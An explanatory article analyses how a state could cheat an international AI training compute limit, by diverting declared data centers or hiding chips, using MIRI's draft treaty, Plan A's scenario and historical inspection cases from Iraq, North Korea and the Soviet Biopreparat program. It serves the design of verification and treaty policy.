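# Diverting declared commercial data centers or building hidden ones: how a state might break an AI training limit

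## What a training limit forbids and the two ways to break it

An AI training limit is a cap on the amount of computation that may be used to create an AI model. Researchers have proposed such a cap as the core of an international agreement, much as earlier treaties capped missiles and warheads. A state that signed the agreement but meant to cheat would have two broad options. It could build a secret data center, or it could run the forbidden training in a data center it had already reported, on machines that foreign inspectors know about. Searching a country for an unknown building requires different people, tools and rights of access than checking the work of a known one, so inspections would have to be designed with both options in mind. No such agreement is in force today, and the limited evidence on cheating comes from draft treaties, worked scenarios and the history of weapons inspections.

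### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that creates or changes those numbers. A program repeatedly passes huge amounts of text, images or practice problems through the model, scores the output and adjusts the parameters slightly. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, and it does not change the parameters. Training a leading model uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, whereas inference continues for as long as people use the model.

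Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, so a chip that does this quickly can usually be used for either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of AI far beyond human ability. According to the *Summary* of its longer study of verification, most chips that run AI models can also train them, so others need to check a state's claim that it uses its chips only for inference. However, a few companies sell chips specialized for inference, and MIRI thinks these would probably be inefficient at pre-training, the long first phase in which a model acquires its general abilities. It adds that a determined state might still manage to use them.

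Computation is attractive to limit because it depends on physical hardware. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm in seconds, but chips are expensive, sit in large buildings and come from very few factories. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The brief also notes that leading models need computing power and that outsiders can measure it.

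### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI in November, contains a draft agreement with articles, definitions and numbers. No government has adopted the proposal, and Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses that need further study. The figures are still useful because they make "a limit on powerful AI" specific enough that a state could be caught breaking it.

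The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on the kind of numbers that AI models use. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Scher and colleagues set a lower limit of 10^23 for further training of models that already existed when the agreement began. They also define a training run to include fine-tuning a finished model and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. A state therefore could not defend a large computation by calling it an adjustment to an old model.

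Under these limits, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B would both have been illegal. Estimates cited by Scher and colleagues put their training at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low ceiling, reasoning that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

A limit on totals would be hard to police if anyone could own any number of chips, so the draft has a second rule, about hardware. Nobody may hold a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip that can perform 990 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format. A chip twice as fast counts as two. The measure ignores memory and the links between chips, which also matter in training, but Scher and colleagues accept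 this because they consider raw speed most important. Chips totaling 16 H100-equivalents cost about $500,000 in 2025, and three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Any larger installation has to be a declared data center, which means the state has reported its location, owner and chips.

The number 16 makes sense given how long a forbidden run would take. The times below are based on H100s running at half their rated speed, which Scher and colleagues also assume in their cost estimates.

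| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP (the limit) | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP (100 times the limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 7.7 months |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

A group with 16 chips could in principle break the limit, but only by running them without interruption for four years. A large commercial data center could break it within hours. The draft's rules for small owners are therefore fairly loose, and it depends heavily on knowing where the large clusters are and what they are doing.

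Better algorithms would erode this arrangement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, the ceiling of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, and to less than one after three, to limit what unmonitored owners can build as tightly as it did at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which is probably its most contentious part. This restriction also matters for cheating, because any chips a state had kept back would become more useful every year that research continued.

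### A hidden data center and a diverted one

A state would need roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about eight months.

The state could put the chips in a hidden data center that it should have reported. The chips would have to come from undeclared stock. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, roughly $31,000 apiece, the chips alone would cost over $300 million, and the state would still need a building, cooling, network equipment and electricity. The officials who obtain the chips, the construction crews, the engineers who connect the power, the technicians and the researchers would all learn at least part of the secret, which would give outsiders many chances to notice something. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for such sites by combining supply-chain records, data on power consumption, satellite and thermal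 images, whistleblower tips and inspections of suspect places. The searchers would not have to know what the chips are computing, because under the draft an unmonitored cluster of this size is a violation even if its owner has never switched it on.

The state could instead take its 10,000 chips from a declared data center that holds 100,000 and whose official business is renting out computing power or answering users' requests. In this approach, called diversion, the chips stay where inspectors expect them but do work that the agreement prohibits. The state buys little or nothing, so its main cost is the revenue those chips would otherwise have earned. Fewer people need to know, perhaps only the research team, the administrators who assign jobs to machines and whoever prepares the records for inspectors. Satellite images would show the same roof and about the same heat as before.

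The signs of diversion are inside the building, in the traffic between chips, the pattern of their power draw and the logs of what they ran. MIRI describes three ways to look for them: requiring data centers to record their activity for later audit, re-running a fraction of that activity on hardware both sides trust, and classifying the work from outside by its power and bandwidth use. It warns that such indirect methods are hard to make robust against someone trying to defeat them. Checks built into the chips might work better, but there is little agreement on whether rival states could rely on them. The experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from those who think two years and tens of millions of dollars would be enough to produce them at scale to those who think it is impossible.

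A state that builds a hidden site must conceal that the site exists, while a state that diverts a declared one must conceal only what it is doing there, which is not necessarily easy. Once a hidden site has escaped notice, nobody checks its work, and the researchers inside can train whatever they like. At a diverted site, the state has to hide the training throughout the run from people who know the address, hold an inventory of the chips and may already have equipment in the building.

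The two methods also differ in how easily inspectors could prove a violation once they find evidence of it. A state would struggle to explain ten thousand undeclared chips in a warehouse. Odd network traffic in a declared data center, however, might have an innocent cause, and the accused state can offer one, so inspectors would need to establish what the computation was before they could persuade anyone else.

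Some schemes fall near the boundary between diverting a declared data center and building a hidden one. A state might scatter its chips over many small sites, each at or below 16 H100-equivalents, and connect them. MIRI expects monitoring of large data centers to encourage this. The draft's definition of a cluster covers this case because it counts chips together if they share a building, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work jointly on one task. Such a network is best treated as a hidden data center, since its owner is hiding the existence of the whole. A state might also rent capacity in another country, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes as a way around controls that depend on where chips are. If the rented data center is a declared one, this is diversion, though the host government may be as unaware of it as the inspectors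 are.

### Breakout

Both routes are covert cheating and depend on the other parties not finding out in time. In a breakout, by contrast, a state openly leaves the agreement or stops honoring it, and uses its declared data centers for prohibited training in full view. Scher and colleagues say their methods for detecting covert violations would not prevent this. They rely instead on keeping chips away from states outside the agreement and on the threat of a response, which starts with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and could extend to disrupting the project.

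Whether that threat is enough depends on how long a breakout takes. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state would pass the draft's limit within hours, but a run a thousand times the limit would take nearly eight months, which gives other governments some time to act. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their agreement leaves too much hardware in place. If the parties destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, they write, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI models. Keeping them also makes secret violations easier, because it leaves a state with declared data centers that it could divert.

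### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits the training of AI models. The United States and China, whose participation Scher and colleagues regard as essential, have only begun to talk. They held their first AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Fortune, 2026). On September 25 the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents, and China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes passages from the two statements in which the parties agree to "exchange views on risks and benefits." The quoted passages do not mention caps, chip declarations or inspectors.

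Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and would not limit training.

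Trump has spoken both for and against regulation. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes." But VOA reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation." Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department also tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

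The latest news gives little reason to revise that judgment. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) described slow progress on a far more modest document, a memorandum between the two militaries on preventing accidents, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time this year. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to conclude an AI safety "pact" at their November 2027 summit in Manchester. Few people know what form it would take, and the US administration resists international regulation, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico.

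## Iraq, North Korea and the Soviet Union: weapons work in declared and secret facilities

No state has yet been subject to an AI training limit, so the best evidence on how governments cheat comes from older arms control treaties. Iraq and North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which nearly all states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them. Foreign inspectors visited reactors in both countries, but both governments hid some of their nuclear work from the inspectors. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but that treaty did not provide for inspectors.

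A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share, usually to about 90% for weapons. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the used fuel. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that getting this material is the hardest step in making a bomb; design and assembly are relatively simple. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the NPT, therefore tracks the material. Each state reports how much it has and where, and inspectors count, weigh and sample it.

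### Iraq's secret enrichment plants

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors looked at little except what a state had reported. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, governments negotiated this limit in 1970 and 1971, and the West European delegations pressed for it. On a routine visit, inspectors could verify nuclear material only at declared locations, and only at agreed points inside each plant. The IAEA could also ask for a "special inspection" anywhere in a country, but it had never used that power at an undeclared site before the 1991 Gulf War.

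Iraq's declared reactors, one from France and one from the Soviet Union, were at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. Both used highly enriched fuel. Inspectors came twice a year. The areas they checked covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Thorne led one of the inspection teams after the war.

Iraq bought a larger reactor from France in 1976. Israel, convinced that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, destroyed it in an air raid in June 1981, and Iraq responded by deciding to enrich uranium in secret. In *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, Albright (1997) drew on Iraqi documents, interviews and his own part in the inspections. He reports that the head of the enrichment program, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, told inspectors it could not have gone ahead without the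 attack. By his account, Iraq hid the program mainly because it feared that an enemy would bomb a declared site, whose location would be known, and it was less concerned about inspectors.

Iraq tried at least five methods of enrichment and spent more than $1 billion on them. It got furthest with electromagnetic separation, in which large magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms so that the lighter uranium-235 lands in its own collector. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and later declassified much of it. Export control lists did not cover the main equipment, and Iraqi engineers could build the prototypes themselves. Iraq planned to make 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb, at Al Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. It was building a copy of the plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km northwest of Baghdad.

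When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Al Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule and its machines kept breaking down. After nine years, the electromagnetic program had produced about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium and almost no uranium that would work in a weapon. Albright thinks that making the first 15 kg of weapon-usable uranium from natural uranium would have taken until at least mid-1993, and probably a year or two longer.

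Still, the program employed many thousands of people, and the IAEA did not find it. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but Thorne writes that nobody had hard information. That changed in early 1991, when an Iraqi scientist defected and described the magnets, though the account seemed barely credible at first. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country.

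The first team arrived in May. At Al Tarmiya, it noticed that the site had drawn an enormous amount of electricity through many identical distribution cabinets. Iraq said the plant made transformers, which did not fit what the team had seen. As soon as the team left the country, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. A second team tracked the discs to a military camp, where guards refused to let it in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment, including the magnets. On July 7, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium.

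Critics concluded that without the war, the IAEA might have learned of the program only when Iraq displayed a finished bomb. Fischer calls this too harsh, but he leaves open whether Iraq could have kept the plants hidden once they reached full production.

Iraq mixed declared and hidden work. The IAEA later noted that much of the secret activity took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research center that inspectors visited every six months. The computing equivalent would be an unreported hall on the campus of a declared data center.

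Iraq also made its own uranium fuel, put it in the declared Soviet reactor without reporting it, and separated a few grams of plutonium from it. Of everything Iraq did, this most resembles diverting a data center. The reactor and all the reported fuel were where inspectors expected them, but the reactor was also doing unreported work, which inspectors missed on their regular visits. However, the IAEA assumes that a first plutonium bomb takes 8 kg, and Iraq's experiment with a few grams does not show that a state could hide production on that scale.

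### The plan to seize the reactor fuel

In mid-August 1990, about two weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to extract the highly enriched uranium from the fuel for the country's two declared reactors, enrich part of it further and build a bomb within six months. The fuel contained 39.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, while Iraq's enrichment plants were still years from producing enough for a bomb.

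The inspection schedule gave Iraq an opportunity to divert fuel. The IAEA measures risk in "significant quantities", the amounts it assumes a beginner needs for a first bomb, which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg. It based the number of inspections on the amount in each plant. Iraq owned more than 25 kg in total, but each reactor held less, and some or all of the fuel in each had already been used, which made it radioactive and harder to process. Fischer presumes that this is why Iraq received only two inspections a year, although the reactors were in the same research center and nothing prevented Iraq from pooling their fuel.

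Inspectors came in November 1990. On November 27, the IAEA announced that it could account for all the material, according to a British minister's answer in Parliament a week later (Hansard 1990). The announcement was correct, because Iraq had not yet touched the fuel. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraqi officials later admitted they had intended to take the fuel after that visit. Inspectors would normally have returned in about May 1991.

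The uranium was in 175 fuel elements, the sealed units that hold a reactor's fuel. The Iraqis planned to process one a day, which would have taken almost six months, close to the full gap between two inspections. Fischer argues that the IAEA should have counted all the uranium in the country, or at least in the research center. That would have meant at least four inspections a year, and inspectors would have discovered the theft within three months instead of six.

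Even three months might have been uncomfortably long. Iraq planned to start with the fuel that was easiest to handle. At one element a day, it could have extracted more than 20 kg of uranium in the first ninety days, over half the total. Inspectors would have discovered the theft before the uranium was made into a weapon, but after most of a bomb's worth had been removed from the fuel.

It is unclear how far the inspection calendar shaped the plan. The Iraqi admission suggests that officials had the November visit in mind, but their extraction equipment was not ready until mid-January 1991, so they would have had to wait until after the visit anyway. They also could not have kept the theft secret until they had enough uranium for a bomb. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonproliferation group, cites an IAEA estimate that Iraq might have had enough for one low-yield bomb by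 the end of 1991. Inspectors arriving in May would have found the fuel missing more than half a year before then. The plan would therefore have given Iraq a head start, after which it would have had to block the inspectors or explain the missing fuel.

Workers had cut the ends off only one fuel element when the American-led bombing began on January 17. The raids wrecked the extraction plant, though the attackers did not know what it was for. Iraqis moved the used fuel out of Tuwaitha during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, where the first inspection team verified it that May. The last of the fuel left the country in February 1994, according to *Nuclear inspections in Iraq*, by Lopez Lizana, Ouvrard and Takats.

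The inspectors did not learn of the plan to misuse declared material until August 1995, although the IAEA had made 634 visits to 151 sites in Iraq by September 1994. General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan that August, and Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents. Such a plan can be very hard to find before anyone carries it out, because the material is still where it should be.

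Iraq is unusual because it tried both methods, which allows a rough comparison. The secret plants took nine years and over $1 billion and produced no bomb, but once running they could have supplied new material every year. The declared fuel might have given Iraq a bomb about sixteen months after the order, but probably only one, and the diversion would almost certainly have been discovered. Iraq chose the declared fuel when it faced a war and speed had become more important than secrecy.

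### The lesson of 1991

Fischer stresses that the routine inspections did what governments had designed them to do. They could confirm that Iraq had not removed any significant amount of declared material, but they could not reveal plants that used none of it. An inspectorate may therefore give a declared site a clean report every six months and still know nothing about the rest of the country.

In July 1991, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told its governing board that to find secret facilities, inspectors would need governments to share intelligence about suspicious places, including satellite images. They would also need an unquestioned right to visit those places at short notice, and the Security Council's backing if a state refused. Governments had been reluctant to share intelligence because it could reveal their sources and what their satellites could do. In 1997 the IAEA adopted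 the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can sign to give inspectors more information and wider access.

Baker reviewed the record of nuclear inspections up to 2023 and found that the older system, built around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. He found no known major failure of the system with the Additional Protocol. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because he found only a few known attempts at serious violations, and his review could not include undiscovered ones.

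### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992, almost five years late. On May 4 it reported its nuclear facilities to the IAEA, most of them at Yongbyon, north of the capital, Pyongyang. The facilities included a small reactor, two much larger ones under construction, and a reprocessing plant that North Korea called a "radiochemical laboratory". Fischer writes that the first of the larger reactors, due in 1995, could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year.

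North Korea showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said came from damaged fuel rods that it had reprocessed once, in 1990. The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from reprocessing. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from a single batch should match each other and the reactor's history. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the inspectors could see by July 1992 that these did not match. The analysis pointed to several rounds of reprocessing. North Korea had evidently made more plutonium than it admitted, but the IAEA could not determine whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

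Samples of other waste might have settled the question. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two unreported structures at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. North Korea had disguised them with planted trees and other camouflage. In September 1992, IAEA officials briefly visited one and saw what appeared to be a one-story building under military control. They later received information that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused a second visit, saying that the site was military and objecting to the IAEA's reliance on another country's intelligence.

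On February 9, 1993, Blix formally asked for a special inspection of both sites, the first time the IAEA had tried to use this power at an undeclared location. On March 12, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On April 1, the IAEA's board declared North Korea in violation and referred the matter to the Security Council, which only invited the country to comply. In May 1994, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in such disorder that inspectors could no longer determine how much plutonium the reactor had made.

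The inspectors discovered the false declaration by checking a declared plant's products against its records. The mismatch gave them grounds to demand access to hidden sites, and satellite images showed them where to look. Checks on known sites and searches for unknown ones can therefore support each other. But proof of a violation did not get the inspectors into those sites. Under the Agreed Framework, an October 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its reactors and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. By Fischer's estimate, the inspection of the suspected waste stores had to wait at least five years.

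### Did inspections push North Korea into hiding?

While inspectors monitored the freeze at Yongbyon, North Korea was acquiring a second way to make bomb material. In October 2002, American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in his 2006 memoir, *In the Line of Fire*, that Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment program, had supplied North Korea with nearly two dozen centrifuges. These are fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium isotopes.

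North Korea denied for years that it was secretly enriching uranium. Then, in November 2010, it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, a new hall at Yongbyon that his hosts said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The last inspectors had left in April 2009. North Korea could hardly have mastered the technology and built such a plant in nineteen months, so it had almost certainly practiced somewhere else first.

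This looks at first like displacement, in which tighter checks on a known site drive the forbidden work to a secret one. The order of events fits, since inspectors caught North Korea at its plutonium plant in 1992, the plant closed in 1994, and centrifuges followed. Centrifuges are also easier to hide than a reactor, which gives off a lot of heat.

Other explanations fit at least as well. The Agreed Framework shut the reactor down altogether, a much bigger step than inspecting it closely. Even a careless inspector would notice the reactor starting up again, so if North Korea still wanted bomb material, it needed another source however good the checks were. Enrichment also gave it a fallback if Yongbyon was bombed or the deal collapsed. Khan was offering a technology that North Korea would have struggled to develop alone.

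Later events also count against displacement as the whole explanation. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and returned to making plutonium at Yongbyon, which suggests that the freeze had been holding it back. But it apparently kept secret enrichment sites even after the inspectors had gone. Analysts suspect one at Kangson, near Pyongyang. A state with no inspectors to deceive must have some other reason to hide its sites, and the obvious one is to protect them from attack.

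Tighter inspections may have encouraged the move to hidden sites, but neither Iraq nor North Korea shows that they were the main cause. Iraq is another counterexample, since it began its secret program when the checks on its declared reactors were light. Without North Korean records, nobody can say how much each of North Korea's motives mattered.

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans making or keeping germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

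The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons program. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for biotechnology and medicines. Biopreparat did produce vaccines and drugs, but it also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox at sites including Obolensk, near Moscow, and Koltsovo, in Siberia. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later put its staff at around 30,000. His memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), describes a plant he had managed at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that could have made about 300 tons of anthrax agent in a wartime production cycle.

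Biopreparat's civilian cover was easy to maintain because its weapons work needed much the same equipment as drug making. Like drug companies, it grew microbes in large tanks, dried them and kept them in secure laboratories, so it could order equipment openly and give its scientists respectable job titles. The cover story also faced little scrutiny. Foreign governments could photograph the buildings from space, but no outsider had the right to enter them, read production logs or take samples from the tanks.

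Even a deadly accident did not expose the Soviet weapons work. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The laboratory was separate from Biopreparat. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the laboratory, but outside scientists could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until after the Soviet collapse. Meselson and colleagues, in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), then showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

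The decisive information about Biopreparat came from people who had worked there. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed the program's size and its work on antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership, which agreed to let a joint team visit four sites in January 1991. What the visitors saw included equipment for testing how germs spread through the air, and their hosts said it was for defense or vaccine research. Alibek, one of the hosts, left for the United States in 1992 and contradicted the official story. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the program had existed.

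Biopreparat had operated under the treaty for about seventeen years. Parts of Alibek's account rest mainly on his word, and some specialists doubt some details, but his and Pasechnik's central claim holds up. If an AI agreement required states to report their data centers but let nobody check what the chips were doing, a cheater would have much the same advantage. Its declared sites would have a real civilian purpose and suitable equipment, and other governments might have to wait for an insider to talk.

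### Where the comparison with computing fails

Nuclear inspectors can learn a great deal about past activity from physical material. At Yongbyon, they used samples taken in 1992 to test North Korea's claim about reprocessing in 1990. In Iraq, they sampled rivers, lakes and canals twice a year for isotopes from undeclared plants. A chip retains almost no such evidence. After a training run ends, it can go back to answering customers' requests, and examining it will not reveal what it computed months earlier. The trained model is a file that its owner can copy to a disk and carry away. Inspectors who arrive later therefore have little to examine unless someone recorded the work at the time.

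The word "diversion" can also mislead. Nuclear inspectors use it to mean removing reported material, so the next inventory finds less than was reported. Diverted chips stay in place, so an inventory in July will match the one in January, no matter what the chips were used for in between.

More frequent visits would help less than they would have in Iraq. Inspecting Iraq twice as often would have halved the time it had before someone noticed the missing fuel. But a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs only 23 days to reach 100 times the draft limit of Scher and colleagues. Even if inspectors came every three months, a state could start training after one visit and finish well before the next. To catch this, inspectors would need continuous records that the state cannot alter, or monitoring equipment that stays in the building.

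In other respects, chips may be easier to control than uranium. Uranium is in the ground in many countries, and Iraq obtained part of its secret stock as a byproduct of making phosphate fertilizer. Advanced AI chips can't be made as a byproduct, and so few factories make them that inspectors could in principle count the factories' output and trace each chip. That would help mainly against hidden data centers. Iraq built its magnets largely from published designs and equipment that nobody controlled, but a state would need a whole industry to make its own advanced chips in secret.

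A chip count would need a starting inventory, and North Korea's case shows how that can be disputed. Its dispute with the IAEA concerned plutonium it had made before its first declaration. An AI agreement would likewise begin after years of chip sales, resales and smuggling, and inspectors would have to reconstruct who owned what. Inspectors can detect uranium and plutonium at close range by their radiation, but they could not find crated chips that way.

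Inspectors need continued access even to things that can be counted. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in July 2025 that it aims to detect the removal of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month. Nearly a year after American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had still not accounted for 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to a confidential IAEA report that Reuters saw and Shafaq News described. Inspectors had weighed and recorded such material before the strikes but could no longer verify it because they had no access.

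Baker thinks that with enough preparation, checking AI training could become about as hard as checking nuclear weapons, which governments have managed. That preparation includes developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and starting with a limited inspection system that can be expanded, as happened with nuclear inspections. He acknowledges that governments will probably accept less cost and intrusion for AI, because they currently treat it as a lower security priority. His optimism also depends on mechanisms built into the chips to record how they are used, since chips otherwise keep no such record.

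## Plan A's hypothetical Chinese programme: the price of a hidden data center

Iraq's enrichment plants give some idea of how much money and time a hidden weapons program takes. Some of the most detailed figures for hidden computing come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year work of fiction with technical supplements, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the story as a recommendation and does not claim it will happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the group gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance.

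In the story, the United States and China agree around the end of this decade to put their AI chips in declared data centers that each other's auditors can inspect. The deal lets AI keep improving up to a ceiling that the two governments raise together, so Plan A is much looser than MIRI's draft. Plan A also has a branch in which China cheats by keeping some chips back for a secret program. The reasoning behind this branch is in a supplement on covert projects and in replies to readers on LessWrong, an online forum.

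### How many chips China could keep back

Plan A estimates with 80% confidence that China could have between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power in undeclared chips when the deal starts. This assumes that China begins collecting the chips one year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States is equally competent in carrying out Plan A's policies. An earlier start or a less careful American government could make the share larger.

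The range also assumes that the United States gets no "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. This is a fairly weak condition, because American officials could strongly suspect that chips were missing without being able to prove it.

According to Plan A, China could not keep back more because most chips are hard to hide. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Kokotajlo's interview puts about 99% of AI computing power in large data centers that a state could declare. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) compares the biggest of these sites to small cities that use the output of entire power plants. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also wrote some of Plan A's text but speaks only for himself. Investigators would trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports that the team expects to find 98.5% of existing chips this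 way. The missing 1.5% is close to the top of Plan A's range, so it is nearer to a bad case than to a typical one.

Customer records are least useful for chips that smugglers have already moved, and there may be many of these. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) published an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The buyers had to evade American export controls, but they did not have to hide the chips from inspectors inside China. The estimate therefore shows that a large covert purchase is possible, but it gives little evidence about whether a state could run the chips in secret for years. If outsiders can't estimate one year's smuggling to within a factor of ten, they will also struggle to agree on a starting inventory.

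The AI Futures Project does not claim much precision for its range. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they say they are still substantially uncertain.

### Half a million chips against 200 million

Plan A's median estimate for the undeclared stock is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without allowing for the chance that the United States detects the program. In the branch where China cheats, Plan A assumes a smaller stock of about 500,000. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 in the scenario, so the hidden program has about 0.25% of the total.

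The table applies Plan A's percentages to that 2029 total and shows how long each stock of chips would take to complete two very large training runs. It assumes the chips run at half their rated speed, as in the earlier calculations for MIRI's draft.

| Undeclared stock (H100-equivalents) | Share of 200 million | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (low end of the range) | 0.1% | 12 days | 3.2 years |
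| 500,000 (the scenario) | 0.25% | 4.7 days | 15 months |
| 1.5 million (the median) | 0.75% | 37 hours | 5 months |
| 2.8 million (high end) | 1.4% | 20 hours | 12 weeks |

About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are doing AI research and development, so a hidden program with 500,000 has roughly one two-hundredth of the world's research computing. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team estimated that even if China had prepared well, the hidden program would have about one-thirtieth of what a leading AI company had before the deal. That would put a leading company at about 15 million H100-equivalents.

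AI developers use chips for their main training runs and for the many smaller experiments that come first. In the scenario, they also use them to run AI systems that do much of the research. A shortage slows all of this work. A training run that took three months on a leading company's chips would take seven and a half years on one-thirtieth as many. The hidden program would have to make do with smaller training runs, fewer experiments and fewer AI systems doing research.

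In the same comments, the team put the chance that such a program would reach "top-expert-dominating AI" undetected before 2040 at around 10%. The term means AI that can do the work of the best human experts faster and more cheaply. The other 90% includes programs that are too slow as well as programs that the United States catches. In the scenario, a typical program would still be unfinished in 2040 even if nobody found it.

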